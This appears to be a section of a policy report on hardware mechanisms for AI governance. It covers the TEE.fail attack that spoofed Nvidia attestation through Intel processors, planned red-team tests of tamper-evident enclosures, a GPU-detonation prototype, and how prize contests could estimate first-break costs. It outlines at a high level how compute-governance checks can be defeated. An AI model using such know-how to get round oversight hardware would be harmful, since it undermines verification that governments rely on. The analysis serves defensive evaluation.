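TEE.fail is the most relevant result for AI governance. Chuang and colleagues ran work on a GPU with none of its protections on and still passed Nvidia's check that they were on. They could also pass off another computer's Nvidia attestation report as their own. The weak point was the Intel processor beside the GPU, and they don't report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip.

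Workload verification has to prevent this kind of attack. A scheme that relied on the affected processors, with no other safeguards, would fail even a target set for amateurs, because the equipment fits within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest category of attacker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a "three-minute attack", although that can't include development time.

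Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in current processors, so the weakness will also last. Some users have responded by accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings. This works only if they trust whoever runs the building, so it does little for an inspector whose job is to check that operator.

These results show that a government can't treat existing confidential computing as a tamper-resistant base for governance features. The researchers didn't attack offline licensing or a purpose-built enclosure, so the results don't show that either would fail.

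### Tests of hardware for AI governance

Several proposals described earlier call for outsiders to attack the hardware. CNAS and Petrie recommend bug bounties, and Longview offers to pay specialists to attack enclosures. Petrie and Aarne want outside experts to attack a complete tamper-evident enclosure under conditions close to a real data centre's. These tests are only planned, so there are no results yet.

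Petrie and Aarne also want to test whether data centres could operate with the enclosure in place. They cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Even an enclosure that stopped every attacker could be unusable if technicians could not make repairs quickly.

One published test involved hardware intended partly for AI governance. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) presents a prototype that would respond to tampering by destroying the GPU with a small industrial detonator that costs about $9. The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly funded the work. Of eight trials with different explosives and arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose and three had little or no clear effect.

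These results fall well short of supporting the talk's description of the method as reliable and suitable for immediate deployment. The arrangement the talk favours destroyed the chip, but the team tried it only once. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success is compatible with a method that works just 5% of the time. Showing that it works at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

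The trials also tested only the destruction of the chip. They included no sensor to detect an intruder, and nobody tried to disable the device first, so they don't show how much an attack would cost. According to the presentation, the device would need safe containment and permits. False alarms would be a worse problem than with an enclosure that only erases keys, because each one would set off an explosive in a data centre.

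Evidence about sensors is also limited. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype enclosure that uses radio measurements to detect intruders, but when they wrote, its developers had tested it only against metal probes. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie bases the case for the distributed blocks on their design. That is a good reason to build a test chip, but it doesn't measure what an attack would cost.

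Ansari considers 20 hardware mechanisms and rates on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, as still needing research and development, partly because there are no working prototypes. Specialists can review a design on paper, but they need a physical chip to measure how often an attack ruins it.

Chip makers could allow this kind of testing without revealing all their secrets. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, ran a public hacking challenge for its RP2350 microcontroller and published the results. An AI chip is far more complicated, but its maker could run a similar contest for the security module alone.

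### From a test result to a cost

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the cost of first breaking a design, since somebody else may find a cheaper way. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000, but found that earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at around $170,000. Anyone who set a target using the earlier figure would have overestimated the protection by a factor of 170.

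The first-break cost also includes labour. If the six researchers on the TEE.fail team had each spent six months on it at a salary of $200,000 a year, their labour would have cost $600,000. Later attackers can learn from the published work, so the first-break cost may fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars before publication to a few thousand afterwards, which is much closer to the price of the equipment.

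A failed attack tells us much less, only that one team did not succeed with the money, time and methods it had. Anderson's group spent years on the 4758, but his chapter doesn't give the hours or the budget, so we can't estimate what the failed effort cost. Even a well-documented failure would not show what a team with ten times the budget could do.

Test results can also go out of date even when the design stays the same. Anderson warns that a security module might pass a test of whether its memory retains old keys, then fail it with the same make of memory chip bought a year later. A certificate for an AI chip would need to cover changes in components, and testers would have to check later batches.

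Prizes can help estimate the first-break cost. Suppose an organiser offers $500,000 to the first team that runs a chip without a valid licence within a year. At $30,000 per chip, a team that ruined 17 chips would spend more than the prize, so the organiser gives each of five teams 20 chips to experiment on, at a total cost of $3 million.

If a team wins after spending $180,000 on labour and equipment and ruining 12 chips, the first-break cost is at most

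$180,000 + 12 × $30,000 = $540,000.

The design then fails any target that requires a first break to cost more than that. It might still meet a target for a large fleet if repeating the attack is expensive.

If nobody wins, the result is harder to interpret. A team that gives itself a 25% chance of winning has a financial reason to spend up to $125,000 of its own money, so the prize mainly tests attacks on about that scale. It gives little evidence about what a state could do with $10 million. A team might also find an attack and keep it secret. In the earlier smuggling example, an unlocked chip was worth $15,000 more than its price, so a cheap way to unlock 10,000 chips could be worth almost $150 million to smugglers.

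Still, an unclaimed prize should make officials somewhat more confident. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that an attack within the teams' means exists, and that each team would have a 30% chance of finding and reporting it. The chance that all five would miss it is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. After the contest, the officials should put the chance that such an attack exists at

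0.17 / (1 + 0.17) ≈ 14%.

This assumes the teams work independently. If they have similar training and try the same ideas, they will tend to miss the same attacks, so the officials should be less reassured. Choosing teams with different skills would be better than adding more of the same kind. The organiser could also raise the prize every six months until somebody won, which would show roughly how much money it takes to attract a successful attack.

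### Deploying first or testing first

One argument for deploying early is that there may not be time to wait. Ansari argues that hardware governance is practical only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and that this period may last about as long as the research takes. Several rounds of testing could also delay flexHEG past its 2027 target, making it too late for the data-centre construction it was meant to be ready for.

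Petrie and Aarne therefore think existing confidential computing could be useful while better hardware is being developed. They suggest it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Countries could also use it temporarily to verify a treaty, along with tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for cheating.

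TEE.fail weakens the argument about domestic regulation, which Petrie and Aarne made several months before Intel acknowledged the attack. A company may no longer need a major effort to mount such an attack if a few employees can do it with published research and $1,000 of equipment. Regulators would then have to rely mainly on the extra safeguards, so they should probably include them from the start.

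Deployment can also produce evidence that laboratory testing can't. Television pirates attacked smart cards much harder than anyone had before, and the industry improved its defences in response. But television companies could replace a broken card relatively quickly and cheaply. A $30,000 AI chip would be harder to replace, and a state that had broken one might not reveal it.

Those who want evidence first can cite the example of confidential computing. Several blockchain projects relied on it to restrain the machines' owners, although the chip makers had not promised to stop physical attacks. One of these projects, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month, and Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could profit undetected. Some projects had dismissed physical attacks as needing expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. In 2024, *Research Directions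 for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* had called for researchers to identify the precise cost of attacks so that designers could allow for it.

The evidence-first view is more convincing where a mechanism would replace an export ban than where it would only add a safeguard to chips that would be exported anyway. The contest above would cost about $3.5 million if somebody won the prize, or roughly 0.1% of the price of 100,000 chips, so expense is not a good reason to skip testing in either case. The year it takes is a bigger drawback, but chip makers could avoid much of the delay by giving prototypes to the attackers while preparing the design for mass production.
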